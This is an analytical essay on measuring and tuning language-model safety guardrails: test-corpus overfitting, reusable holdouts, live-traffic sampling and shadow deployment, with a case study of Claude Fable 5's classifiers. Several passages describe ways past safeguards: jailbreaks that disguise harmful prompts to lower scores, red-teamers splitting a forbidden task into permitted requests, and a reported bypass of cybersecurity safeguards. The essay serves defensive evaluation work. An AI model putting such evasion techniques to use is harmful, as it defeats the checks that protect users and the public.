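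Chen and colleagues' detector sorts inputs into clusters. They rescaled and shifted the score within each cluster, which in effect gives each cluster its own threshold. They fitted these adjustments using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of benign data from two sources that the detector had not seen in training. For one of their detectors, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.27 and 0.75 before the adjustments, depending on the language model, and between 0.96 and 0.99 after them. They measured this gain on held-out unsafe data. If they had fitted the adjustments to the same items they scored, nobody could tell how much of the gain was real.

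Rewording a guard's instructions gives a team even more freedom to fit the test corpus, because each wording can change every score. A team that adds a sentence to deal with one failed prompt has in effect written a keyword exception. Retraining on observed failures gives the most freedom. A large model can memorize the failed prompts, and the next test run then partly measures that memorization.

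These methods can all produce real improvements. For example, retraining on missed attacks may teach the classifier to recognize a whole family of them. But its score on the old corpus would also rise if it had learned only those particular prompts, so a higher score no longer shows which of the two happened.

### Evidence from reused image test sets

Image recognition researchers have reused the same test sets for years with less overfitting than the theory allows. Mania and colleagues describe new test sets that other researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, by carefully following the original procedures. Models generally scored lower on the new sets, but newer models still did better than older ones. Adaptive overfitting should have lowered the newer models' scores more, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the old sets. A new test set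 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, also showed no overfitting.

Mania and colleagues propose model similarity as the explanation. Among 66 ImageNet models, an average pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Models tried during large automated searches on CIFAR-10 were also similar to each other. Two models that fail on the same images get lucky or unlucky scores on the same test sets, so trying both is only slightly more likely to produce a lucky score than trying one.

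A larger test set also makes scores more reliable. The ImageNet test had 50,000 images, enough to score about 257,000 models fixed in advance with a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Allowing for similarity between models raises the number of models about fourfold. With 1,000 images, the score of even one model of average accuracy would be off by more than a point nearly half the time.

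Similarity probably protects guardrails as well, since successive versions often share a base model and most of their training data. When flags are rare, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of similarity, because even unrelated classifiers agree on nearly every prompt. The old and new versions compared earlier disagreed on 26 of 10,000 benign prompts, but two unrelated classifiers with the same false-positive rates would disagree on only about 50. The 12 false positives that both versions shared are better evidence, because unrelated classifiers would share almost none.

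Other explanations that Mania and colleagues list apply less well to guardrails. One is that tasks with many classes are harder to overfit, but a guardrail usually has only two, safe and unsafe. Another is that researchers learn little from each test because they often check only whether a new model beats the previous best, but a guardrail team that reads every failure learns much more.

The image studies are therefore a good reason not to worry much about comparing a few dozen similar versions by their total scores on a large corpus. They provide little evidence about a corpus of a few hundred prompts whose failures people read and patch one by one, because a keyword exception can fix a single prompt, while a change to an image model's design affects its answers on all pictures.

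### Signs of overfitting in a run history

The clearest sign of overfitting is a gap between results on the old corpus and results on fresh prompts that widens with repeated runs. In this invented history, the team occasionally scores a new sample collected and labelled the same way as the corpus.

| Invented example: run and latest change | False positives in 10,000, old corpus | False positives in 10,000, fresh sample | Misses in 1,000, old corpus | Misses in 1,000, fresh sample |
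|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: launch version | 20 | 21 | 200 | 203 |
| 10: retrained on newly collected attacks | 19 | 20 | 160 | 166 |
| 20: twelve keyword exceptions added | 8 | 19 | 158 | 171 |
| 30: retrained on missed prompts from the corpus | 6 | 20 | 70 | 164 |

The first retraining helped on both sets, so the gain was real. The keyword exceptions helped only on the old corpus. The second retraining removed 88 misses on the old corpus but only seven on the fresh sample, which chance could easily explain. A gap between the two sets that was present from the first run and stayed the same size would instead suggest that the fresh prompts were harder or that the annotators had labelled them differently.

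When counts are small, the gap can at first be hard to distinguish from chance. If the two sets had the same underlying false-positive rate, a difference as large as 8 against 19 false positives would occur about 5% of the time, and one as large as 6 against 20 about 1% of the time.

Several other signs don't require fresh labels:

- **The score only ever rises.** Some changes should make things worse, so a log without failed attempts probably leaves them out. Without the number of discarded variants, nobody can estimate how much luck the best one had.
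- **The gains are confined to failures that someone read.** If the team reads half of the misses and fixes most of those, a general improvement should also fix some of the unread half.
- **A rule matches the corpus but almost nothing else.** If one prompt in a representative corpus of 10,000 stands for a real kind of question, a million live messages should contain roughly 100 like it.
- **The threshold sits in a narrow gap between known failures.** If moving it from 0.69 to 0.70 noticeably changes the results, the team may have placed it to suit a few particular prompts.

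Signs of overfitting are hard to read on small test sets, as in the log of GuardNet's versions that Neves and colleagues published. From version 3 to the final version, the best F1 rose from 0.872 to 0.923 on the 50 synthetic prompts and from 0.667 to 0.714 on JailbreakBench. The gap between the two sets barely changed, which is some evidence against overfitting between those versions. But the published scores imply that errors on the synthetic prompts fell only from five to three, and the starting score on JailbreakBench was no better than flagging every prompt would give.

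The log also lists the same three components, averaging and threshold of 0.65 for the last two versions. One scored 0.872 on the synthetic prompts and the other 0.923, but the log doesn't record what changed between them.

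## Keeping a test corpus usable over many runs

A team can make a test corpus last longer by telling developers less about the results, and can replace the corpus before overfitting becomes serious. However, less feedback makes failures harder for developers to fix, and replacing the corpus means labeling new prompts.

### Regression sets and estimation sets

Many teams use one corpus both to check that old mistakes stay fixed and to estimate error rates. These jobs need separate corpora.

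A regression set is a collection of past failures, such as attacks the guardrail missed and harmless prompts it blocked. It can stay the same for years, and developers can study it as much as they like. But its pass rate doesn't measure how the guardrail performs on live traffic. Suppose the invented service's regression set has 300 items and the current version gets 290 of them right. That 97% is neither a detection rate nor an accuracy, because the set contains only cases that once went wrong. Adding a batch of new failures would lower the figure even if the guardrail stayed the same.

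An estimation set is a sample of the prompts on which the team wants to know the guardrail's error rates. The team must draw it by a fixed rule, hide it from everyone who tunes the guardrail, and replace it from time to time. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which includes a checklist for builders of language-model benchmarks, recommends keeping a held-out set of items for this purpose. Well-known public prompts are a poor choice. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that popular prompt-injection datasets are in the pretraining data of any detector built on a modern language model.

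### A budget of runs

The ease.ml/ci system from Renggli and colleagues treats an estimation set as something that developers use up. It works in five steps:

1. The people in charge of testing write a pass condition, for example that a new version must be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one. They also state the error they can tolerate and how reliable the answer must be.
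2. They set a budget of runs, such as 32.
3. The program calculates how many labelled examples this requires.
4. Each time developers submit a version, the program tests it and returns only "pass" or "fail". The testers decide in advance whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass or a fail.
5. When the budget runs out, an alarm asks for a new test set, and the developers can have the old one as development data.

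For a tolerance ε and a permitted chance of error δ, the basic sample size is:

$$n = \frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

M is the number of different versions that could reach the test. If developers never learn the results, M is 32 for 32 runs. If they learn whether each version passed, they may write a different next version after a pass than after a fail, so M is 2³² to cover every possible sequence of results. A reliability of 0.9999 means δ is 0.0001.

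| Use of the test set, reliability 0.9999 | Labels at a tolerance of 0.01 | Labels at a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 46,000 | 1,800 |
| 32 runs, results withheld | 63,000 | 2,536 |
| 32 runs, pass or fail revealed each time | 157,000 | 6,279 |
| A new test set for each of 32 runs | 2.0 million | 81,000 |

Revealing only "pass" or "fail" after each run requires relatively few extra labels, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible histories of results. At a tolerance of 0.01, each further run adds about 3,500 labels. Revealing an exact count with 10,000 possible values would add about 13 times as many.

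A middle option is to retire the test set once a version passes. Until then, developers have seen only failures, so there is only one possible history of results and 63,000 labels are enough. This suits a condition that versions rarely pass, such as a ten-point improvement.

Renggli and colleagues regard 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month as practical because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Two seconds is far too short to judge a long prompt against a written policy.

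### Tolerances for low false-positive rates

A tolerance of one percentage point is too loose for a false-positive budget of 0.2%, because a version with a true rate of 1.2% could appear to meet the budget. Tightening the tolerance to 0.1 points multiplies the required sample by 100, to 15.7 million benign prompts for 32 runs that each reveal pass or fail.

Like the DKW inequality, the basic formula has to allow for rates near 50%. At 0.2%, the variance of each result is about 125 times smaller. The Chernoff bound takes this into account and requires about 166,000 prompts to stop a version with a true rate of 0.3% from measuring 0.2% or less. Renggli and colleagues suggest similar refinements for accuracy, including exact binomial calculations. When they tested eight versions of an emotion classifier, a low-variance bound let them use 5,509 test items instead of the 44,268 required by the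 basic formula.

Their other way to save labels is to label only the items on which the old and new versions disagree. They calculate that 2,188 labels per new version are enough for a tolerance of one point if the versions disagree on at most 10% of items. That figure omits the correction for repeated use. With 32 runs, each revealing a pass or fail result, it would be nearer 6,800.

### Telling developers less

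Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, argue for one-word answers in science generally. A researcher can explore one part of the data freely but learns only whether each hypothesis holds on the hidden part, not how well it fits. The researcher can then use the hidden data to reject an enormous number of false hypotheses, provided they stop after confirming a few true ones. A second small holdout provides the estimate of fit for the hypotheses that pass. A guardrail team that wants to publish a detection rate could use a second holdout in the same way.

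Some teams want a score as well as a verdict. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to provide one in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and can overfit to the public leaderboard. The method shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so developers can't exploit small random gains. If the invented classifier's best miss rate so far is 20% and the margin is two points, a version that misses 19% of attacks still gets "20%", while one that misses 17.4% gets "18%".

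With k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of:

$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

To limit overfitting, the competition site Kaggle relied mainly on restricting how often people could submit, and to some extent on rounding scores. Blum and Hardt show that this kind of leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. When they deliberately attacked both Kaggle's method and their alternative, the Ladder, the accuracy of Kaggle's method fell quickly while the Ladder's barely changed. On submissions from a real Kaggle contest, where little overfitting had occurred, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

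The guarantee weakens if one entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams in one company would have the same effect if they tested on the same corpus and shared their results.

A more basic limitation for guardrails is that the Ladder tracks the best version so far, so a version that performs much worse gets the same result as one that hasn't improved. The Ladder can help developers choose between candidates, but a team re-running an evaluation to check whether something has broken needs a separate pass mark.

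### The reusable holdout

Thresholdout, an algorithm Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, gives developers numerical results while revealing little about the holdout. For each question, such as a classifier's accuracy, it calculates the answer on both the open training data and the hidden holdout. If the two answers differ by less than a tolerance T plus random noise, it returns the training answer. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and deducts one from an overfitting budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

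A developer who isn't overfitting therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout and can query it a very large number of times. Only answers that expose overfitting use up the budget.

The researchers tested Thresholdout on the random labels described earlier, where an ordinary holdout had reported over 63% accuracy for a classifier that did no better than chance. With T set to 0.04 and noise of about 0.01, Thresholdout reported accuracy to within about four points of the true 50%. When they made 20 of the 10,000 features informative, the procedure still found a good classifier, so it had not hidden the real signal.

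These settings were looser than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, answering 100 questions to within four points, with a budget of ten, would take about 86 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues say those values aren't meant for direct use, so in practice the experiment is the better evidence.

A tolerance of four points is also far too coarse for false positives. If developers patched a guardrail until it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the open prompts but 1% of the hidden ones, the gap would be under the tolerance and Thresholdout would normally report 0.1%. The method is more useful for detection rates, which are much higher.

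### The overfitting meter

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes a system designed around how developers actually work, which is by reading failures and fixing them. The system gives developers a validation set they can read freely and keeps an encrypted test set that only the annotators can open.

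After each new version, the meter shows one of several signals, usually five, each representing a range for the gap between the validation and test results, such as zero to five points. A large gap means that developers have overfitted to the validation set and should replace it. The researchers call this gap empirical overfitting, and the gap between the test set and the true distribution distributional overfitting. Nobody can measure distributional overfitting directly, so the system requires a test set large enough to keep it within a stated limit, and a new test set when the budget of runs is used up.

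Testing ten versions with a limit of one point and 99% confidence would take 380,000 labels in total if each version had a new test set. Using one hidden test set with a five-signal meter takes 108,000. A variant of the meter needs fewer labels but shows only the worst signal so far, so developers can't tell whether their latest change has reduced the gap.

In the invented run history, retraining on missed prompts left 70 misses on the old corpus and 164 on a fresh sample, which the meter would show as a gap of 9.4 points. But the meter would not reveal the false-positive problem in the same row, because the rates of 6 and 20 in 10,000 differ by only 0.14 points. To detect it, a guardrail team would need a second meter with much finer ranges and a low-variance bound.

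Hubis and colleagues also assume that the data don't drift and that annotators don't pass test items to developers informally. Discipline can prevent informal sharing, but the data in live services routinely drift.

### Full replacement or partial rotation

Replacing the whole corpus removes any overfitting to it, but new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones, because the new prompts may be easier or harder. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) objects that making a new test set is likely to introduce systematic bias. The effect can be large. On the replacement image test sets described earlier, accuracy fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet, and Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, attribute most of this to distribution shift.

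The team can link the two series by running the current guardrail version on both corpora at the changeover, as in the January and July example. Chance alone can produce a considerable difference between the two results. On two corpora of 20,000 benign prompts each, a version with a true false-positive rate of 0.2% would typically give false-positive counts that differ by about nine.

Partial rotation replaces only some of the prompts each time, say a third every quarter. Results on the prompts that remain can be compared directly with earlier runs, without differences between samples affecting the comparison. But a prompt stays in use for nine months on average, so developers' choices can adapt to it for longer. The team should randomly choose which prompts to retire. If it retires the ones that failed, the remaining corpus becomes easier and the next score rises even if the guardrail hasn't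 improved.

Fregonara and colleagues offer some evidence against replacing test sets too readily. They trained 36,000 models and compared choosing settings on a validation set with choosing them on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated the results, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. The ranking of models hardly changed. However, each choice was among 30 randomly drawn configurations, and nobody read the failures. The finding therefore has the same limits for guardrails as the earlier image studies.

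*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that refreshing a benchmark makes contamination less likely but doesn't show that the benchmark measures the right thing. If the prompts in a fresh corpus are labelled under the wrong policy, the corpus is still a bad test.

### Corpora held by an outside party

An outside organization can withhold the test prompts from the developer. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls this private benchmarking by a trusted third party and says it creates significant bottlenecks. The paper also describes an alternative, dynamic benchmarking, which keeps adding test items newer than the model's training data.

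Private prompts are hard to use on a hosted model because its owner receives every prompt in plain text. Contracts and promises not to log the test help only if everyone keeps to them and nobody makes a mistake. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe a trial of a technical solution. They ran two sets of private prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. One set came from AILuminate, the MLCommons consortium's safety benchmark, and the other came from Singapore's AI safety institute and covered harmful content in the local context. The enclave kept the prompts hidden from Google and the model hidden from the evaluators.

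An enclave produces a signed record of the software it is running, and each side checks this record before sending anything in. The protection fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. In this trial Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip manufacturers.

Hiding the prompts also doesn't stop a company from picking the version that scores best on them. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private model variants on a public leaderboard and published the best one. A company could do the same with hidden prompts if the outside party returned exact scores for as many versions as the company submitted, so the outside party also needs to limit the number of runs.

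Outside corpora are most useful for measuring a guardrail's detection. They can include attacks that the company's own staff haven't thought of, but their benign prompts may not resemble the company's traffic, and the policy they follow may differ from the company's.

### Engineers need to see failures

The main objection to hidden corpora is that engineers can't see which cases failed, so they can't fix them. An engineer who learns only that a version failed doesn't know whether it blocked nurses asking about doses or missed a new jailbreak.

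Releasing each retired corpus, as ease.ml/ci and ease.ml/meter both do, answers much of this objection. Engineers can then read every failure without distorting future scores, add the failures to the regression set, and use the rest for training or choosing thresholds. Until then, they can study an open development set collected in the same way, which should contain most of the common kinds of failure.

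If a prompt in the hidden corpus exposes a serious hole in the guardrail, the team should tell the engineers immediately and retire the corpus early, because leaving a known hole open for three months is worse than losing a few thousand labels.

### A year of monthly runs

Suppose the example service tests one new version a month. It wants to reject versions with a false-positive rate of 0.4% or more, or a detection rate of 75% or less. For each limit, it accepts at most a 5% chance of passing even one such version during the year. Developers learn only whether a version passed.

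With the original 10,000 benign and 1,000 harmful prompts, these rules would reject too many good versions, so the team doubles both sets. The table compares four ways of replacing the resulting corpus of 22,000 prompts.

| Invented example: replacement plan | Labels in the year | False positives allowed in 20,000 | Chance that a version with a true rate of 0.2% meets the false-positive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
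| New corpus every month | 264,000 | 56 | 99% |
| New corpus every quarter | 88,000 | 54 | 99% |
| A third replaced every quarter | 44,000 | 47 | 88% |
| Same corpus all year | 22,000 | 44 | 77% |

The pass marks become stricter the longer prompts stay in use, because developers could have adapted to more results. With a new corpus each quarter, seven versions could be tested on each corpus (one in the first month, two in the second and four in the third), or 28 in a year. A version with a true false-positive rate of 0.4% has a 0.13% chance of producing 54 or fewer false positives, so the chance that at least one of 28 such versions does so is at most 28 times that, which is under 4%.

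A test corpus can be used for a whole year if it stays hidden, but replacing it every quarter is better, even if overfitting is slight, because attacks and users change within the year. Monthly replacement needs three times as many labels as quarterly replacement and gains almost nothing.

| When | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Start of each quarter | Someone who doesn't tune the guardrail seals a new corpus, scores the current version on it and keeps the result private |
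| Each month | The same person tests the new version and announces a pass if it has at most 54 false positives and catches at least 1,557 of the 2,000 attacks |
| End of each quarter | The team releases the old corpus with all its scores, compares the current version's results on the old and new corpora, and adds the failures to the regression set |

A version with 80% detection and 0.2% false positives would pass both conditions about 98% of the time. A version with 0.3% false positives would still meet the false-positive limit about a quarter of the time. If that is too often for a team, it needs to test with more benign prompts.

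At 30 seconds each, 88,000 labels would take about 730 hours, most of it spent on benign prompts that no version of the guardrail flags. If the 20,000 benign prompts are a random sample of live messages, only about 20 of them are harmful, too few to affect the false-positive rate. Annotators then need to label only the messages that at least one version flags, perhaps 130 a quarter, mixed with an equal number of unflagged messages so that they can't guess which ones were flagged. Adding 2,000 attacks a quarter brings the year's total to about 9,000 labels, or 75 hours. Each corpus that the team has to retire early, because of a leak or a rewritten policy, adds about 2,300 labels.

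## Watching live traffic and adjusting the threshold after launch

After launch, an operator can spot a guardrail's false positives much more easily than the harmful messages it misses. Every flagged message goes into a log that someone can read, and a wrongly blocked user may complain. A harmful message that gets through looks like any other answered message, and its sender has no reason to report it, so the operator finds most misses only by searching for them.

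### Why complaints push the threshold up

Suppose that 2% of the invented service's false flags lead to a complaint. That is about 40 complaints a day at a threshold of 0.7 and almost none at 0.9.

| Invented example, per day | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 40 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 28.6% | 75% |
| Harmful messages flagged | 800 | 600 |
| Harmful messages missed | 200 | 400 |

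The operator can observe the first three rows but not the last. Complaints fall and precision rises, and the drop from 800 to 600 could be mistaken for a drop in attacks. A team that tunes on complaints alone will keep raising the threshold, because nothing it looks at gets worse.

Some guardrail software makes this bias hard to avoid. Future AGI's *Guardrail fires on the wrong requests*, a help page for one such product, explains that reviewers can record a verdict on any request that a check flagged. A request that no check flagged has no feedback controls, so a reviewer can't mark it as a miss from its own log entry. The product doesn't retune itself on these verdicts. This is a good thing because nearly all of them would be evidence for a higher threshold.

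Users also have to know about an intervention before they can complain. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it planned to quietly lower the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at building frontier language models. Critics objected to the secrecy, and a day later the company switched to visibly downgrading such requests to a weaker model, as Understanding AI reported. Under the original plan, a student mistaken for a rival developer would have received a poor answer without knowing why, and Anthropic would have been less likely to hear about the mistake.

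### Finding missed messages by sampling

False positives are easy to measure on live traffic. If the hypothetical service's team reads a random 500 of the day's 2,798 flagged messages, it will find about 357 false flags. That puts the false-positive rate between roughly 0.19% and 0.21%, a much narrower range than the test corpus gave with its 10,000 benign prompts.

The 200 missed messages are spread among 997,202 unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain about two of them, and a count of two is compatible with anything from 24 to 720 misses a day.

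The team could sample messages that score between 0.3 and 0.7, where misses are more common. This band contains 48,112 messages a day, 160 of them harmful, so a sample of 10,000 would include about 33 harmful messages. But it would exclude the 40 harmful messages that score below 0.3. A new jailbreak could easily add to those, since most of the prompt injections that Biswas's detectors missed scored close to zero.

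Weighted sampling combines the two approaches. The team samples both bands at different rates, then counts each harmful message it finds as many times as needed to represent the messages it didn't read:

$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_i \frac{1}{q_i}$$

The sum covers the harmful messages that the annotators find, and q is the probability that message i was sampled. The estimate is right on average as long as every unflagged message could have been sampled. If only messages that score between 0.3 and 0.7 are sampled, the estimate leaves out any harmful messages that score lower.

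| Invented example: score | Unflagged messages per day | Messages read | Each one represents | Harmful messages expected in the sample | Estimated misses per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 48,112 | 5,000 | 9.6 | 16.6 | 160 |
| Up to 0.3 | 949,090 | 5,000 | 190 | 0.21 | 40 |

In four samples out of five, the lower band contains no harmful messages and the estimate is about 160 misses. In most of the others, it contains one, which adds 190 to the estimate. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 95 misses, compared with 141 for a random sample of the same size. Random sampling would need about 22,000 labels to match that precision.

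The lower band remains the main source of uncertainty. After six months of weekly samples, the team would have found only five or six harmful messages there, and the guardrail could still be missing anywhere from about 15 to 90 a day in that band.

A second detector that makes different mistakes can help a team choose which low-scoring messages to sample at a higher rate. Zhang and colleagues had Fable 5 assess its own conversations after responding, and a team could use a similar assessment here. The formula still works if the other low-scoring messages keep a small, known chance of selection.

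Labelling errors also matter more in the lower band. If annotators wrongly mark one benign message in 1,000 as harmful, five of the 5,000 low-scoring messages will be wrongly counted as misses. Each counts as 190 misses in the estimate, so together they add about 950 to a figure that should be 200. A second person should therefore check every harmful label from this band.

Some attacks can't be found by reading single messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes red-teamers who divided a forbidden task into requests that the company's policy allows. In four sessions they reached their goal, but only with help from a second, weaker model. An annotator who read one of those requests alone would correctly label it benign. Including whole conversations in the sample would expose some such attacks, though not those spread over several conversations.

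Reports from outsiders also reveal misses. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Such a report shows that a weakness exists, but not how often people exploit it.

A team can only sample messages that it has kept. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring that business customers' traffic on its most capable models be kept for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and partly to identify false positives. For Fable 5.1, it announced an alternative in which large customers store the data in their own cloud accounts and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects confidential material, but it means the people who set the threshold no longer routinely read the messages.

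### The order of a change

Future AGI recommends switching a check from blocking to warning or logging before tuning it, then moving the threshold by 0.05 to 0.1 and re-testing after each move. Logging first is sensible for a new check, but if the check already protects a service, this lets attacks through while the team experiments. It is safer to keep the old threshold in force and record what the new one would have done.

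Equal steps in the threshold can also change the number of false flags by very different amounts, as they did across the invented service's four thresholds. If the team has saved the scores, it can count how many verdicts a new threshold would change before applying it to the live system.

A retrained classifier produces new scores, so the team has to run it on live traffic in shadow deployment, as Anthropic did for a month with its final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Suppose the invented service tests a new version this way.

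| Invented example: one day of shadow deployment | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag | 760 | 1,140 | 1,900 |
| Only the new version flags | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Only the old version flags | 40 | 858 | 898 |
| Neither flags | 110 | 996,592 | 996,702 |

The next step is to review the 1,398 messages whose verdict changes, which takes about 12 hours at 30 seconds each. The new version catches 90 harmful messages that the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one caught, a gain of 50 a day. It also makes 448 fewer false flags.

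The team can measure the change in detection between the two versions without finding the 110 harmful messages that both miss, because those messages don't affect the difference. This makes a change in detection much easier to measure on live traffic than detection itself.

Reviewers should also look for a common theme among the 40 newly missed messages. If most of them ask about one weapon, the new version has a serious weakness that the net gain doesn't show.

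Moving only the threshold changes verdicts in one direction. Raising it releases harmful messages along with benign ones, so the team has to decide whether releasing the benign messages justifies letting the harmful ones through.

Shadow deployment can't show how people react to a new guardrail, because the new version doesn't block anything. Once it does, users reword refused messages and attackers probe for gaps. The old guardrail also keeps blocking, so a new response classifier never receives the end of an answer that the old one cut off.

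A limited release fills some of these gaps. The invented service might give the new version to 5% of accounts for a week while the old version runs in shadow on the same accounts. It should assign whole accounts at random, because if it assigned individual messages, an attacker could resend a request until it reached the weaker version.

Before the release starts, the team writes down a rollback condition for each error rate.

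| Invented example: one week, 5% of accounts | Expected | Return to the old version if |
|---|---|---|
| False flags by the new version | About 540 | There are more than 620 |
| Harmful messages only the new version catches | About 32 | They don't outnumber those that only the old version would have caught |
| Harmful messages only the old version would have caught | About 14 | Any one of them is severe |

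A version with a false positive rate at the service's 0.2% limit would produce about 700 false flags in the week, so a cutoff of 620 separates the expected result from an unacceptable one. The calculation treats false flags as independent, but they tend to cluster among the same users, so the team should also count the affected accounts. Checking both error rates means reading about 1,150 messages, which takes ten hours.

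The limit on false flags and the test of detection are both necessary. Without the test of detection, a much higher threshold would always pass, and without the limit on false flags, a much lower one would.

The team has to keep the old classifier installed, with its own threshold and instructions, so that it can roll back quickly. If the limited release goes well, the team releases the new version to everyone and continues the weighted sampling.

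If attackers are already using a bypass, the team may shorten the procedure by releasing a stricter guardrail immediately and dealing with the false positives afterwards. The team rarely has an equally good reason to hurry the release of a looser one.

### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The company said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

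*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about the cybersecurity classifiers, explains that "conservatively" meant deliberately setting them to flag some requests that the company knows are probably benign. Anthropic calls this zone a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

One purpose of the margin is to miss fewer harmful requests, as with any lower threshold. Another is to weaken jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker disguises a harmful message on the invented service so that its score falls from 0.85 to 0.65. A threshold of 0.7 would let the message through, but a threshold of 0.5 would still block it. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks are narrow, so they reach only into the margin, where requests are unlikely to be dangerous. A margin doesn't stop a disguise that brings the score close to zero.

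The company launched before narrowing the margin because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and wanted people in other fields to have the model soon. Waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". The company also considered a fallback to Opus much better for the user than a refusal.

Live data reveals more about flagged messages than unflagged ones, which supports launching with a low threshold. At 0.3, the invented service would flag 50,910 messages a day, and reviewers could learn from them how far to raise the threshold. At 0.9, it would flag 800, and reviewers would learn almost nothing about the 400 harmful messages below the threshold. But the false positives from a low threshold burden legitimate users, especially those whose work resembles the forbidden topics.

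Those users objected within hours. Besides the complaints about protein and cancer terms described earlier, ilsoftware.it reports that the open-source community argued that hidden restrictions would hinder legitimate research, prevent people from measuring the model objectively, and widen the gap between large commercial laboratories and independent groups. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

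### What Anthropic's figures measure

Between June and November, Anthropic published a series of figures about these safeguards. They count different things.

| 2026 | Change | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with a wide margin | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |
| June 30 | New cybersecurity classifier | Over 99% blocked | Attempts with one reported bypass |
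| August 7 | Rewritten biology policy and retraining | About 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with revised cybersecurity safeguards | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer than Fable 5.1 | Blocks in early testing on three products |

None of these figures is a false-positive rate. The launch figure of under 5%, for example, doesn't show how many of the fallbacks were mistakes.

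The June 30 change followed a dispute with the US government. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and made it do security work it should have handed to the weaker model. When the government learned of their report, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on June 12. It restored access on July 1.

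Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could do the same security work, and it classed the bypass as minor. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it is trying to get its product back on sale. It also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but that is a different claim from the bypass being minor.

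To close the gap, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it doesn't say how many attempts it tested. Because the company trained the classifier specifically for this technique, the figure is like a result on a regression set. It shows that the company fixed a known failure, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier detects new attacks.

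Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. A single publicized miss had pushed the guardrail toward more false positives. Complaints about false positives push a threshold the other way, and neither pressure depends on how common the errors are.

The August change replaced the biology policy and the classifier trained on it, so it was much more than a change of threshold. If people's requests stayed about the same, the 85% drop in biology fallbacks means that the new safeguards allow at least 85% of the requests that triggered those fallbacks before. By the company's revised standard, no more than about 15% of the original biology fallbacks were correct, unless the new classifier misses harmful requests that the old one caught.

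The August post doesn't give enough evidence to rule out that exception. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful research content and for dual-use content, which could serve good or bad ends. But the post gives no test set, sample size or miss rate, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from a narrower margin that lets more harmful requests through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the update did little for professional biologists.

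In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same 85% as a drop in flags on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. The August post had described it as a drop in all biology-related fallbacks. These are different measurements, though both claims could be nearly true if elementary questions made up almost all the fallbacks.

The September figure for cybersecurity changes in a similar way within one post. Anthropic first writes that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", then says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. The second figure is a fall in the flag rate, and part of that fall comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Flagging such a request was correct under the old policy but would now be a false positive.

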